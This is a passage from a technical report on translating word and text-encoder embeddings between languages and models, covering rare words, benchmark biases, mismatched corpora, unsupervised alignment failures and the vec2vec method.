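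Polish-to-Czech translation also had exceptions. Accuracy was 59.4% for masculine plural past-tense verbs, although only 2% of them were among the 10,000 most frequent Polish words. Dative singular nouns had a larger share among those words, 13%, but their accuracy was lower, at 26.1%.

Next the team compared common and rare lexemes in the same grammatical form. They called a lexeme common if its most frequent form ranked in the top 20,000 and rare if that form ranked below 60,000th. Rare lexemes generally did worse. But some forms, including plural imperatives and Slavic dative singulars, were difficult even when the lexeme was common.

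A further test offered only the inflected forms of the correct translation as candidates, so the map had to find the right form but not the right lexeme. The Polish-to-Czech map was right every time on masculine and feminine accusative singular adjectives, whether the lexeme was common or rare. Rare verb forms remained difficult, especially from French to Spanish. Czarnowska and colleagues concluded that the maps handle common forms well, even for rare lexemes, but fail on rare forms.

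That conclusion applies to choosing the form. Comparing the results with those of the full search gives a rough idea of how often the map found the wrong lexeme instead.

| Direction | Correct in the full search | Correct only among forms of the right word | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan to Portuguese | 62.8% | 20.3% | 16.9% |
| French to Spanish | 47.8% | 30.2% | 22.0% |
| Polish to Czech | 42.0% | 38.6% | 19.4% |
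| Russian to Slovak | 25.7% | 53.6% | 20.7% |

The third column covers cases where the mapped vector was closer to the right form than to any other form of the same lexeme, but closest to a different lexeme. These cases make up more than half of the errors in all four rows. Some of the closest words may have been good synonyms that the dictionary lacked. Even so, rare inflections explain much of the fall between frequency bands but are not the main source of errors overall.

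fastText can also build a vector for a form it has never seen, using only the letter sequences. Including pairs with such forms lowered accuracy from French to Spanish from 47.8% to 26.7%, which implies that the map got only about 8% of them right.

To reduce the grammatical errors, the team then let two words form a pair during the rounds of refitting only if they had the same grammatical form. This helped every Romance language pair a little, raising French to Spanish from 47.8% to 50.2%. Slavic results were mixed. Polish to Czech rose from 42.0% to 44.4%, but Ukrainian to Russian fell from 68.4% to 61.1%. The constraint also left fewer words to train on, since many lacked a grammatical label, and this may have caused the losses. Small gains are about what one would expect, because better word pairs improve only the rotation.

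Excluding rare words when fitting the map sometimes improves accuracy a lot. When Ruder and colleagues restricted pairing to the 40,000 most frequent words in each language, English-to-Hindi accuracy rose from 10% to 32%. The restriction made little difference for English to German, where the map already worked.

### Rare technical terms

"Escrow", "estoppel" and "indemnity" are rare lexemes that usually appear in a common form, the singular noun. To translate them, a map has to distinguish "estoppel" from "waiver", which the full search tests. In that search, Czarnowska and colleagues found that rare lexemes generally did worse than common ones in the same form. Their good results for rare lexemes in common forms show only that a map can identify "estoppel" as a singular noun.

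Letter sequences also help less with terms like these. *Hablaremos* shares its stem with frequent words, but "escrow" has hardly any related words. Letter sequences might help more with a long compound such as "counterindemnity", because its parts occur in other words.

In *Evaluating Bilingual Word Embeddings on the Long Tail*, Braune, Hangya and colleagues (2018) built test sets of rare words from different specialised fields and found that the leading mapping methods of the time failed on them.

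Many mistakes on less common words are near misses. Ruder and colleagues list German-to-English examples in which their method disagreed with an earlier one. Their method translated *Umverteilungen* ("redistributions") as "reforms", *deregulieren* ("deregulate") as "liberalise" and *Eurokraten* ("eurocrats") as "eurosceptics". The earlier method got "deregulate" right but translated "redistributions" as "inequities". The wrong translations are all on the right topic, as expected with noisy vectors, but a reader who relied on the last of the three would confuse European Union officials with their opponents. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such errors are.

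### Benchmarks made of common words

Most accuracy figures published before 2019 came from tests on common words, so they gave little sign of a problem with rare ones. Many of these figures come from MUSE, a set of 110 dictionaries that Conneau and colleagues released with their unsupervised procedure. Most MUSE test words rank among the 10,000 most frequent in their language, so the 81.7% accuracy from English to Spanish mainly describes common words. Other test lists stopped at the 200,000 most frequent words, and one at the 10,000 most frequent.

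Czarnowska and colleagues examined the 12 MUSE dictionaries that link French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. On average, the test lists included 3% of the forms of each verb they covered, compared with 67% in the new dictionaries. They also found that about 20% of the test words shared a lexeme with a training word. One test list, for example, contained the French *perdent* ("they lose") when the training list contained *perdre* ("to lose"). Czarnowska and colleagues worry that a model could memorise the lexeme and then only have to find the right ending. This should inflate accuracy only slightly for a rotation fitted on thousands of pairs, but a more flexible map could benefit more.

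MUSE also contains many names. In *Lost in Evaluation*, Kementchedjhieva, Hartmann and Søgaard (2019) had annotators label every word in MUSE's German, Danish, Bulgarian, Arabic and Hindi dictionaries. About a quarter were proper names, such as "Wisconsin" and "Skype". A name refers to something but has no dictionary meaning, so its vector depends heavily on which facts the training text happens to mention.

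For 279 names that appeared in both dictionaries, accuracy was 89% from English to German but 51% from English to Danish. Accuracy on other words was about the same for German and Danish. The researchers suspected that the English Wikipedia shared more content with the German Wikipedia than with the Danish one, because the German one had 2.3 million articles and the Danish one had 0.2 million.

They tested this by replacing the Wikipedia vectors with ones from less closely matched collections of text. The new German vectors came from web pages, while the English ones came from a mix of web pages, Wikipedia and the British National Corpus.

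| German to English | Wikipedia in both languages | Less closely matched text |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 69.0% | 64.0% |
| Verbs | 57.9% | 55.5% |
| Adjectives and adverbs | 66.4% | 59.4% |
| Proper names | 83.0% | 37.6% |

Names went from the easiest category to by far the hardest, while ordinary words lost at most seven points. The change of training text may not explain the whole drop, because the new vectors came from word2vec instead of fastText. Still, a benchmark score that includes names partly measures how similar the two training texts are. Including technical terms that appear in only a few documents could have the same effect, since their vectors would depend on whether both models had trained on similar documents.

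Errors in the dictionaries can also make maps look worse than they are. On English to Bulgarian, one method seemed to beat another by 6.7 points. Kementchedjhieva and colleagues checked the disagreements by hand and found that the real gap was 0.1 points, because many of the "wrong" answers were valid translations missing from the dictionary. Most of these were other inflected forms of a listed word. A dictionary with such gaps can't measure how well a map handles inflection, which is one reason to prefer dictionaries with nearly complete sets of forms.

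### When rare words score higher

Some results seem to contradict this. *Bilingual Lexicon Induction via Unsupervised Bitext Construction and Word Alignment* (Shi, Zettlemoyer and Wang, 2021) reports better scores on rarer source words in most of its 12 language pairs. Participants in a 2020 competition that used the same test data saw a similar pattern.

Their method searches Wikipedia in two languages for sentences with similar meanings, using a multilingual text encoder called CRISS, rather than mapping word vectors. A second program matches the words within each pair of sentences. The simplest version scores a possible translation by dividing the number of times the two words match by 20 plus the number of times they appear in the same sentence pair. If "escrow" matches its correct translation in 10 of 12 shared sentence pairs, the score is 10/32, or 0.31. An unrelated word that shares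 one sentence pair with "escrow" and matches it by accident gets 1/21, or 0.05. So even a dozen sentence pairs can be enough to find the translation of a rare word.

The test's scoring also favours rare words. It uses the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of proposed translations that are correct) with recall (the share of listed translations that the method finds). Frequent words tend to have more senses and therefore more listed translations. Suppose the test lists four translations for "charge" and one for "escrow", and a method proposes one correct translation for each. Precision is perfect for both words, but recall is only 25% for "charge", so its F1 score is 0.4, while "escrow" gets 1. Top-1 accuracy favours frequent words, because any of the four translations of "charge" would count as correct. This difference in scoring may explain much of the apparent conflict with Czarnowska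 and colleagues, who used top-1 accuracy.

A frequent word with several senses is also harder to translate, whichever score is used. Its word vector blends the senses, and the sentences containing it support several different translations. The extra text for frequent words helps translation, but their extra senses make it harder, and the balance can differ between languages. Shi, Zettlemoyer and Wang found that the trend for each method varied from one language pair to another. Their test words came from lists based on MUSE, so many of the rarer ones were probably common by Czarnowska and colleagues' standards.

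The same experiments are evidence that vector maps are weak on rare words. With a seed dictionary, the text-mining method had an average F1 score of 72.4, compared with 41.5 for VecMap, a widely used method that rotates one set of fastText vectors onto another. The gap was larger for low-frequency words. VecMap's vectors came from Wikipedia and a huge collection of web pages, so a shortage of text can't explain this. For many rare words, the text seems to have contained enough information for a correct translation, but a single vector per word did not preserve it. The comparison is imperfect because CRISS was a multilingual model from the start, whereas VecMap had to join two separately trained spaces.

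Translations missing from the test dictionary don't account for the gap either. The researchers checked 20 random Chinese-to-English "errors" from each method. Of the text-mining method's errors, 18 were acceptable translations, compared with 11 of VecMap's. VecMap had translated the Chinese for "Tianjin" as "shanghai", "lily" as "peony" and "tangible" as "intangible".

Shi, Zettlemoyer and Wang also tried making the sentence pairs by machine translation instead of searching for real ones. For high-frequency source words, the machine-translated pairs worked better than real ones in six of the 12 language pairs. Once rarer words were included, real sentences worked better in 11 of the 12, possibly because translation systems replace rare words with common ones, so the correct rare translation may never appear in their output.

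### Rare words in current language models

Recent language models handle rare words well in most sentences, but they capture less of what is particular to each word. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) tested models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 4 and Mistral families on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model passed a pair if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The test covered 67 grammatical contrasts, with 1,000 pairs per contrast in each of three frequency bands. A typical content word in the most common band occurs about 11 times per million words of English, while one in the rarest band occurs about once per 14 million words.

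The seven base models (those without further training to follow instructions) lost only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy from the most common band to the rarest. Losses were much larger when the answer depended on the grammar or meaning of a particular word. For example, "Splicers weren't readjusted" is grammatical but "Splicers weren't flounced" is not, because "readjust" takes an object and "flounce" normally doesn't. When White and Arase asked the models directly whether such sentences were acceptable, accuracy fell by 15 points on one set of passives and by 18 points on sentences where the answer often depended on whether a noun referred to a man or a woman. Accuracy held steady on most contrasts marked by a visible ending, such as a plural -s, and improved on a few.

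Some of the rare sentences were hard for people too. On contrasts chosen because the models had declined on them, native speakers couldn't decide in 33% of cases in the rarest band, compared with 16% in the most common. When White and Arase kept only the pairs on which at least two of three people chose the intended sentence, the models' decline on these contrasts shrank from 6.7 points to 4.2.

The much smaller models tested by Algayres and colleagues showed a similar split. Accuracy was lower on the rarest words than on the most common ones, by about 30 points for word meaning, 18 to 20 for inflection and 8 to 13 for agreement. It remained above chance even for words seen once in training. Placing a training sentence containing the rare word before the test sentence raised accuracy on meaning by about five points for words seen fewer than eight times. As with text mining, the surrounding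 words supplied information that the model had not stored well.

This matches the results from Czarnowska and colleagues' dictionaries, where a map could find the right ending for a rare adjective more easily than the right word. But the newer tests measure the probability a model assigns to a sentence, so they don't show how well a map would translate "flounce" from one current model's embedding space to another's.

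Sorting a current model's vocabulary by frequency is hard because developers rarely publish the training text. *SLoW* (2025), a method that helps language models translate by giving them dictionary entries for rare words, estimates frequency from web resources instead. White and Arase used public frequency estimates and found that every base model assigned lower probability to sentences with rarer words. Public estimates could therefore help two agents find the words in a clause that are probably rare for both models. They would not identify words that are common in one model's training text but rare in the other's.

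## Controlled experiments on mismatched corpora, sizes and training methods

The dictionary tests sorted words by frequency but mostly used the two models as they were. To find out which differences between models make a map fail, researchers have to train the vectors themselves and change one thing at a time. Søgaard and colleagues did this in 2018 for the unsupervised procedure that Conneau and colleagues had introduced in 2017. They varied the kind and amount of text, the training method and the number of dimensions. Other groups continued this work until about 2022.

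All of these experiments used word vectors, which multilingual language models and text encoders have since replaced for most purposes, so the accuracy figures are outdated. The experiments are still useful because word vectors take little compute to train, which let researchers choose exactly which text to train each model on.

### Crossing three kinds of text

Conneau and colleagues had worked mainly with Wikipedia, whose editions cover similar topics in different languages. Søgaard and colleagues added the proceedings of the European Parliament and a collection of medical documents. The medical collection was the smallest, at 1.1 million sentences, so they cut every corpus to that size. They then trained fastText vectors on each corpus and tried all nine corpus combinations for each language pair, such as English parliamentary text with Spanish medical text.

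English to Spanish translation worked well when both sides used the same kind of text, but accuracy was close to zero in the six mixed combinations. Accuracy for Finnish and Hungarian was poor in all nine combinations, although Hungarian reached 45% accuracy with the full Wikipedias.

Shrinking the corpora also lowered English-to-Spanish accuracy, from 81.19% with the full Wikipedias (a table in the same paper gives 81.89%) to 46.52% with the smaller ones. The full Spanish Wikipedia had about 16 million sentences, so this change removed more than nine-tenths of the text. It eliminated less than half of the correct translations, whereas changing the kind of text on one side eliminated nearly all of them.

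Differences in how the two corpora use words can't easily explain a score near zero. "Administration" usually means a government in parliamentary debates and the giving of a drug in medical documents, so a map might well get it wrong. But both kinds of text presumably use "three", "water" and "because" in much the same way, and the procedure failed on almost everything.

### Changing the training method

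Next, Søgaard and colleagues kept the text the same and changed how they trained the Spanish vectors. The English vectors always came from the skip-gram version of fastText, with a window of two words on each side. For Spanish they tried both skip-gram and CBOW, the version that predicts a word from its neighbours. They also varied the window size and the length of the letter sequences that fastText uses.

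| Spanish settings | Skip-gram | CBOW |
|---|---|---|
| Same as English | 81.89% | 0.00% |
| Window of 10 words | 81.28% | 0.07% |
| Letter sequences of 2–7 instead of 3–6 | 80.74% | 0.00% |
| Both changes | 80.15% | 0.13% |

Making the context window five times as wide lowered translation accuracy by less than one point, but switching to CBOW reduced it to zero. The CBOW vectors themselves were fine, since their similarities between Spanish words correlated with human judgements at about 0.7, about the same as for the skip-gram vectors.

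In *Why is unsupervised alignment of English embeddings from different algorithms so hard?*, Hartmann, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2018) removed differences between languages by mapping English to English. They took two separate samples of the English Wikipedia, each with more than 400 million words, and trained vectors with five methods. When both sets of vectors came from the same method, the unsupervised procedure matched at least 99.2% of 1,500 test words with themselves. It matched none for any of the ten pairs of different methods, even when both methods had used the same sample.

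Then they fitted a Procrustes map for the same ten pairs with 5,000 seed words, and accuracy was between 96.7% and 99.9%. So a nearly perfect map existed for every pair, but the unsupervised procedure did not find it. In the failed runs, the discriminator quickly learned to distinguish mapped vectors from genuine ones, and the map never improved enough to prevent this. Centring the vectors and scaling them to equal length made no difference.

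The seeded result may not extend to rare words, since benchmark test words are mostly common. Hartmann and colleagues also found that the training methods treat rare words differently. GloVe, which fits vectors to counts of how often words occur together, makes rare words point away from the vocabulary's average vector, and fastText has a similar bias. A method based on singular value decomposition (SVD) shows no clear effect of frequency. A rotation between GloVe and SVD vectors could therefore align common words nearly perfectly and still misplace rare ones.

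### Fewer dimensions

Søgaard and colleagues also repeated their tests between English and seven other languages with 40-dimensional vectors instead of 300-dimensional ones. The table shows these results, the results with seed pairs, and Δ, a measure of how different the two spaces are. This report explains Δ later.

| English to | No seeds, 300 dimensions | No seeds, 40 dimensions | Identical words as seeds, 300 dimensions | Δ |
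|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.9% | 50.3% | 82.6% | 2.07 |
| Polish | 46.8% | 20.1% | 52.6% | 2.56 |
| Turkish | 32.7% | 22.0% | 39.2% | 3.14 |
| Hungarian | 45.1% | 21.8% | 46.6% | 3.27 |
| Greek | 0.1% | 24.2% | 43.0% | 5.01 |
| Estonian | 0.0% | 13.5% | 31.5% | 6.61 |
| Finnish | 0.1% | 15.3% | 28.0% | 7.33 |

With fewer dimensions, accuracy fell for the four languages on which the method had worked, as expected when vectors hold less information, but rose for the three on which it had failed. The rise is unlikely to be luck, because only about one run in ten succeeded for these three languages in 300 dimensions. If each figure comes from a single run, all three would succeed by chance about once in a thousand times.

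The researchers suggested that 300-dimensional vectors overfit to rare peculiarities of each language. A simpler explanation is that the search is easier in fewer dimensions, since a rotation has 780 adjustable angles in 40 dimensions and 44,850 in 300. The seeded results support this explanation, because the same 300-dimensional vectors gave much better translations than the 40-dimensional ones when the procedure started with some word pairs.

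### Whether a good map existed

For most of these scores near 0%, the evidence points to matching failure, not to the absence of a good map.

Identical words worked well as seeds even though some are false pairs, such as *once*, which means "eleven" in Spanish. They worked even for Greek, where the shared words were presumably names, numbers and foreign words in the Latin alphabet. Identical words weren't especially easy to translate, since the unsupervised map did worse on them than on other words, which the researchers attributed to names and loan words.

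Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2019) reran this test in *Density Matching for Bilingual Word Embedding* and got better results for several languages, including 45.0% instead of 28.0% for Finnish. They also compared the identical words with a 5,000-word dictionary as seeds. From English into the six harder languages, the dictionary was only 0.7 to 3.9 points better, so most of the remaining errors must have a cause other than the crude seeds.

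The same experiments contain an even clearer sign of matching failure. Zhou and colleagues ran the unsupervised procedure in both directions for each language.

| Language | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 0.1% | 59.8% |
| Hungarian | 50.2% | 0.1% |
| Polish | 53.9% | 0.0% |
| Turkish | 45.4% | 0.0% |
| Greek | 39.1% | 59.0% |
| Estonian | 1.7% | 0.1% |

A rotation that maps the Finnish space onto the English space can be reversed to map English onto Finnish. The two spaces were the same in both directions, so the successful map from Finnish shows that a usable map into Finnish existed. Only Estonian failed in both directions, and using identical words raised its scores to 29.7% and 40.6%.

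The evidence is weaker for mismatched text. Using identical words as seeds gave decent results for many of the mixed combinations of parliamentary, encyclopedic and medical text, so much of the collapse there was also matching failure. But Søgaard and colleagues noted in their slides for the 2018 conference that "performance still deteriorates" with these seeds when the domains differ. Seeds don't remove differences in how the corpora use words or supply words that one corpus hardly contains.

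### Self-learning without seed pairs

If the map exists, a better search should find it. In *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings*, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2018) replaced the discriminator with a method that starts with a very poor dictionary and gradually improves it.

1. **Describe each word by its similarities.** For each of the 4,000 most frequent words, the method lists its similarities to all the others in the same language and sorts them from highest to lowest. Sorting removes the need to know which similarity belongs to which word.
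2. **Match similar lists.** The list for "two" looks more like the one for the Italian *due* ("two") than the one for *cane* ("dog"). Pairing words with similar lists gives a first dictionary. From English to Italian, only 0.52% of it was correct.
3. **Fit and repeat.** The method fits a rotation to this dictionary, uses the rotation to make a better dictionary, and repeats. At first it ignores a random 90% of the possible pairs in each round, which stops it from settling too early on a bad solution.

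The vectors came from less closely matched text than in most earlier tests. For example, the English text was a general web crawl and the Spanish text was news. In ten runs for each language, the adversarial procedure succeeded three times for Italian, nine for German, six for Spanish and never for Finnish. Self-learning succeeded in every run.

Its average accuracy for Finnish was 32.6%, compared with 32.9% for the best earlier method that used a 5,000-word dictionary. The earlier failure on this pair of corpora therefore came entirely from the search. Both methods still mistranslated about two-thirds of the test words.

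Artetxe and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time. Without CSLS, the correction for hubs, accuracy fell to zero in all four languages. A hub can attract many wrong pairs in the early dictionary, and the next rotation is fitted to those mistakes. The random omissions were essential only for Finnish. Building the dictionary from the 100,000 most frequent words instead of the top 20,000 lowered accuracy slightly, from 48.1% to 46.5% for Italian, and took about 13 times as long.

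Matching can still fail with self-learning. Zhou and colleagues found that self-learning scored 0.0% between English and Chinese in both directions and 2.9% from English to Japanese. Starting from identical words instead raised the scores to 37.4% for English to Chinese and 48.5% for English to Japanese.

### Domain mismatch in a full translation system

Artetxe and colleagues used web and news corpora, which all cover a wide range of topics. *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?* (Marchisio, Duh and Koehn, 2020) tested self-learning on a much larger mismatch, between United Nations documents and web pages. Self-learning was the first stage of a system that learns to translate whole sentences without any translated text. The system maps vectors for words and short phrases, builds a rough phrase dictionary from the map, and then improves by training on its own translations.

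They measured the accuracy of the dictionary and the quality of the final translations into English, which they scored with BLEU. BLEU ranges from 0 to 100 and is based on how many word sequences match a human translation. The accuracy ranges below come from 10 or 11 runs, and the BLEU scores from the first run.

| Source text and English text | French accuracy | French BLEU | Russian accuracy | Russian BLEU |
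|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same UN documents | 48.0–50.2% | 27.6 | 32.2–34.0% | 23.7 |
| Different UN documents | 37.9–39.1% | 27.0 | 25.1–27.0% | 21.2 |
| Web pages and web pages | 25.9–27.6% | 22.4 | 0.0–24.7% | 13.8 |
| UN documents and web pages | 0.0–17.3% | 3.9 | 0.0–0.1% | 0.7 |

Both corpora were adequate in themselves, and translation failed only when they were paired with each other. Web pages on both sides gave usable French translations with less than half as much text as the mismatched pair had.

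The ten French runs with mismatched text show two separate causes of error. Five had an accuracy below 0.1%, and the other five were above 15%. The runs near zero are matching failures, since the same corpora produced a working map in the other five. The mismatch also lowered accuracy when matching succeeded, because the successful runs reached only 15–17%, less than half of the about 38% reached with different UN documents.

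The final translations showed the same pattern. When Marchisio and colleagues reran the whole system once with a working map, the BLEU score rose from 3.9 to 17.4, still about ten points below the score for matched text.

Part of the remaining loss may come from missing words. Among English words that occurred at least ten times, two halves of the UN corpus shared 54% of their vocabulary, while the UN and web corpora shared 26%. The rest could come from differences in how words are used, or from noise in the embeddings of words that are common in one corpus and rare in the other. The experiment can't separate these causes. For Russian, every mismatched run failed, and there was no seeded run to show how good the best map would have been.

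Marchisio and colleagues also found that repeating the mapping on the same vectors gave almost the same result each time. The outcome changed only when they trained new vectors, so small random differences in training decided whether the search succeeded. Someone with two finished models can't retrain them until a run works, and would need seed pairs instead.

This weakness appears with more than one training method. In *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?*, Kim, Graça and Ney (2020) used a system that starts from a language model pretrained on both languages. In ten translation tasks, mismatched text and dissimilar languages again severely reduced translation quality. Systems trained with 50,000 translated sentences beat the best unsupervised result every time.

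### Predicting failure from the shape of the two spaces

To judge in advance whether two spaces are similar enough to map, Søgaard and colleagues proposed measuring how much their graphs of nearest neighbours differ, because requiring the graphs to match exactly is too strict a test.

The measure starts from each graph's Laplacian, a matrix with one row and one column per word. The diagonal holds the number of links each word has, and every link between two words adds a −1 in the corresponding cells. The eigenvalues of this matrix are a set of numbers that summarise how the graph is connected. They don't depend on the order of the words, so they can be compared across languages. With both sets sorted from largest to smallest, the distance is

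Δ = Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ (λ₁ᵢ − λ₂ᵢ)²

where λ₁ᵢ and λ₂ᵢ are the i-th eigenvalues of the two graphs. For each graph, one finds how many of the largest eigenvalues are needed to exceed 90% of their total, and k is the smaller of the two numbers.

Suppose "doctor", "nurse" and "hospital" are all linked to one another in one language, which gives eigenvalues of 3, 3 and 0. If the other language has no link between "doctor" and "nurse", its eigenvalues are 3, 1 and 0. Both graphs need two eigenvalues to pass 90% of their sum, so Δ = (3 − 3)² + (3 − 1)² = 4. A Δ of zero means that the eigenvalues used are equal, but it doesn't guarantee that the graphs match, because different graphs can have the same eigenvalues.

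For each language pair, the researchers calculated Δ from ten random samples of ten words and their translations. Accuracy without seeds was lower where Δ was higher, with a correlation of −0.89. Greek, Estonian and Finnish, the three languages that failed, had the three highest values of Δ.

This correlation is based on only eight language pairs, the seven in the table above and Estonian to Finnish. With so few pairs, a standard 95% confidence interval is about 0.5 to 0.98. In the same data, Δ correlates less strongly with accuracy (0.69) when identical words serve as seeds. Δ may therefore partly predict whether an unsupervised search will succeed, rather than how good the best map is.

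Dubossarsky, Vulić and colleagues (2020) retested the measure on 556 language pairs in *The Secret is in the Spectra*. Its correlation with accuracy was between 0.33 and 0.53, depending on the dictionaries and the mapping method. They calculated the measure from the 10,000 most frequent words instead of small samples of translations, so this isn't an exact repeat. Still, a correlation of 0.53 accounts for only 28% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 79% for a correlation of 0.89.

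Dubossarsky and colleagues had more success with a measure that doesn't use graphs. It compares how widely the two sets of vectors spread along each main direction, and its correlations were between 0.53 and 0.76. They used only Wikipedia vectors with identical settings, so their results don't show whether the measure can detect mismatched text.

### How much is under-training

Languages that are hard to align with English usually also have small Wikipedias. *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?* (Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard, 2020) reports a correlation of 0.72 between the size of a language's Wikipedia and the accuracy of a map from English. The researchers wanted to know how much of the apparent difference between languages comes from a lack of training. Their maps used 1,000 or 5,000 seed pairs, so matching failure is an unlikely cause of the errors.

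The first experiment mapped English to English, with full training on one side and less text on the other. Both sides used the same source and method, so almost all errors should come from too little training. The map was perfect on the 5,000 most frequent words once the smaller side had 1 million sentences. Words ranked between 20,000th and 50,000th needed 5 million sentences, more than most small Wikipedias contain.

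Stopping the training early had a similar effect. Frequent words needed about 400 million training steps and less frequent words about 600 million, with one word of text per step. A Wikipedia of 14 million words provides only about 210 million steps in the usual 15 passes.

The English-to-Spanish results also fit the prediction that rarer words need more text to overcome sampling noise. Results for frequent words stopped improving at 1 to 2 million Spanish sentences, while those for less frequent words kept improving up to about 10 million. Adding seed pairs helped much less than adding text. Vulić and colleagues scored the maps by mean reciprocal rank, which gives a word 1 point if its correct translation comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. With full training, going from 1,000 to 5,000 seed pairs raised the score for the least frequent group from 0.62 to 0.66. When they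 also refitted the map on its own dictionary, the extra pairs made no difference.

To compare languages fairly, the team then cut the Spanish Wikipedia to the size of a smaller one. They also matched the articles' topics and finally replaced inflected forms with dictionary forms, so that "spoke" and "speaks" would both become "speak". The table compares Spanish with Basque, both mapped from English.

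| Training text | Spanish | Basque | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Wikipedias | 0.757 | 0.466 | 0.291 |
| Same amount of text | 0.662 | 0.411 | 0.251 |
| Same amount and same topics | 0.663 | 0.420 | 0.243 |
| Inflections also removed | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.129 |

Vulić and colleagues concluded that most of the variation between languages comes from the amount of text and the training, not from the languages themselves. The Basque results only partly support this. Using the same amount of text closed about 14% of the gap, and matching the topics closed another 3%. Removing inflections closed 39%, but inflection is a real difference between the languages. The remaining 44% is unexplained. The gap narrowed because Spanish got worse, while Basque never improved on its original score.

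The gap between Spanish and Quechua was 0.506 with the full Wikipedias and disappeared when both languages had about 400,000 words of text, because Spanish fell from 0.572 to 0.037 while Quechua scored 0.054. With so little text, Spanish is as hard to map as Quechua, so Quechua's poor results aren't evidence that the language itself is difficult. The similar scores at this size also don't show that Quechua would do as well as Spanish with more text, since two scores near zero can hardly differ.

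Other pairs fall between these cases. Training on equal amounts of text closed three-quarters of the small gap between Spanish and Galician, a closely related language. It closed only about a third of the gap between Bengali and Tamil, which fell from 0.101 (scores of 0.253 and 0.152) to 0.069 (0.193 and 0.124).

The training objective also affects how well two spaces match, even when the text stays the same. In *IsoVec*, Marchisio, Verma and colleagues (2022) added a penalty to skip-gram training that pushed new vectors towards the geometry of an existing English space. They used between 8 and 15 million words of news in each of three languages. With seed pairs, the best version raised accuracy into English from 14.4% to 17.1% for Ukrainian and from 15.2% to 16.9% for Bengali. The Tamil gain, from 11.6% to 11.8%, was within the variation between runs. Even with vectors trained to match,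 more than four in five test words were mistranslated, as one would expect if the main problem with corpora this small is too little text.

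## Tests on current text encoders

The methods for word vectors relied on word frequencies and shared words, which aren't available for text encoders. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced vec2vec, the first method for translating a text encoder's vectors without seed pairs. They were considering a security problem in which an attacker obtains a leaked database of vectors, but has neither the documents nor the encoder that produced the vectors. The attacker knows only that the documents are in English, and has a different encoder.

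The main tests covered five encoders, all of which produce vectors of 768 numbers. They are small by the standards of 2026.

| Encoder | Year | Backbone | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR | 2021 | T5 | 110 million |
| E5 | 2022 | BERT | 109 million |
| GTE | 2023 | BERT | 109 million |
| Stella | 2023 | BERT | 109 million |
| Granite | 2024 | RoBERTa | 278 million |

Five encoders give 20 directions of translation. Six of these connect encoders with the same backbone, and 14 connect encoders with different ones.

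### How vec2vec works

A Procrustes map converts vectors directly from one space to the other, while vec2vec converts them through a third, latent space that it learns during training. Each encoder has an input adapter, a small neural network that converts its vectors into the latent space, and an output adapter that converts latent vectors back into the encoder's own space. Between the adapters, one shared network processes the vectors from every encoder.

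To translate from Granite to GTE, vec2vec applies Granite's input adapter, then the shared network, then GTE's output adapter. If it uses Granite's output adapter instead, the result should match the original vector. All the parts are neural networks, so they can bend the embedding space, unlike a rotation.

Training adjusts all the parts together to reduce four losses, or penalties.

1. **Adversarial loss.** As in the 2017 procedure for word vectors, discriminators try to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, and training makes this harder for them. Two discriminators work in the encoders' own spaces and two in the latent space.
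2. **Reconstruction loss.** A vector that goes into the latent space and back to its own encoder's space should come back unchanged. The penalty is the squared distance between the two.
3. **Cycle-consistency loss.** A vector translated from Granite to GTE and back to Granite should also come back unchanged.
4. **Distance-preservation loss.** The dot products among translated vectors should be consistent with those in the target space.

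A translator could satisfy the adversarial loss alone while sending passages about football to where GTE embeds passages about cooking, and vice versa. The translated vectors would look genuine as a set, although each one was wrong. Cycle consistency wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because translating back could undo the swap. Distance preservation penalizes such swaps, since football and cooking have different similarities to other topics.

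In a test translating GTE embeddings to GTR, the full method had a top-1 accuracy of 91%. Accuracy fell to 0% when Jha and colleagues removed the cycle-consistency loss, the distance-preservation loss or the discriminators in the latent space. The failed translators' outputs still had an average cosine similarity of 0.49 to 0.58 with the correct GTR vectors, compared with 0.04 for untranslated vectors.

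### Results on Wikipedia text

Jha and colleagues took their training text from Natural Questions, a dataset of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. For each pair of encoders, they embedded one million passages with one encoder and a million different passages with the other. Each passage was 64 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Training took one to seven days on a graphics processor, and they kept the best of several runs because adversarial training is unstable.

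For the test, they used both encoders to embed new passages from the same dataset. A translation counted as correct if its nearest vector among 8,192 candidates was the target encoder's own vector for the same passage. Between different backbones, top-1 accuracy ranged from 82% to 100% and averaged 95%. Without translation, it was 0%.

The three encoders built on BERT scored 99% to 100% with one another, but their vectors already matched 99% to 100% of the time even without translation. This is presumably because the encoders began with similar coordinates and kept them through later training.

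### The same translators on medical records

Jha and colleagues then applied the translators, without further training, to 8,192 patient records from MIMIC, a hospital database. The number of candidates was the same as before, so the accuracies can be compared with the earlier ones. The table shows seven of the 14 directions between different backbones.

| Direction | Cosine, Wikipedia text | Top-1, Wikipedia text | Cosine, medical records | Top-1, medical records |
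|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0.80 | 99% | 0.74 | 60% |
| Stella to GTR | 0.82 | 100% | 0.75 | 56% |
| GTR to Granite | 0.81 | 99% | 0.78 | 51% |
| Granite to Stella | 0.79 | 98% | 0.72 | 13% |
| Granite to GTE | 0.87 | 95% | 0.85 | 8% |
| GTR to E5 | 0.83 | 84% | 0.82 | 1% |
| E5 to GTR | 0.74 | 82% | 0.66 | 1% |
| Average of all 14 | 0.81 | 95% | 0.76 | 21% |

For translations from Granite to GTE, the average cosine was only 0.02 lower on medical records than on Wikipedia, but top-1 accuracy fell from 95% to 8%. Checking only the cosine would miss this failure. The average rank of the correct vector went from 1.2 to 346. The translations still landed in roughly the right part of the space, but on average about 4% of the other records were closer to the translation than the right one.

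The cosine similarity hardly changed because an encoder's vectors all share a large component. Dar estimates that the average vector accounts for 30% to 70% of each vector's length, so even unrelated texts can have a high cosine similarity.

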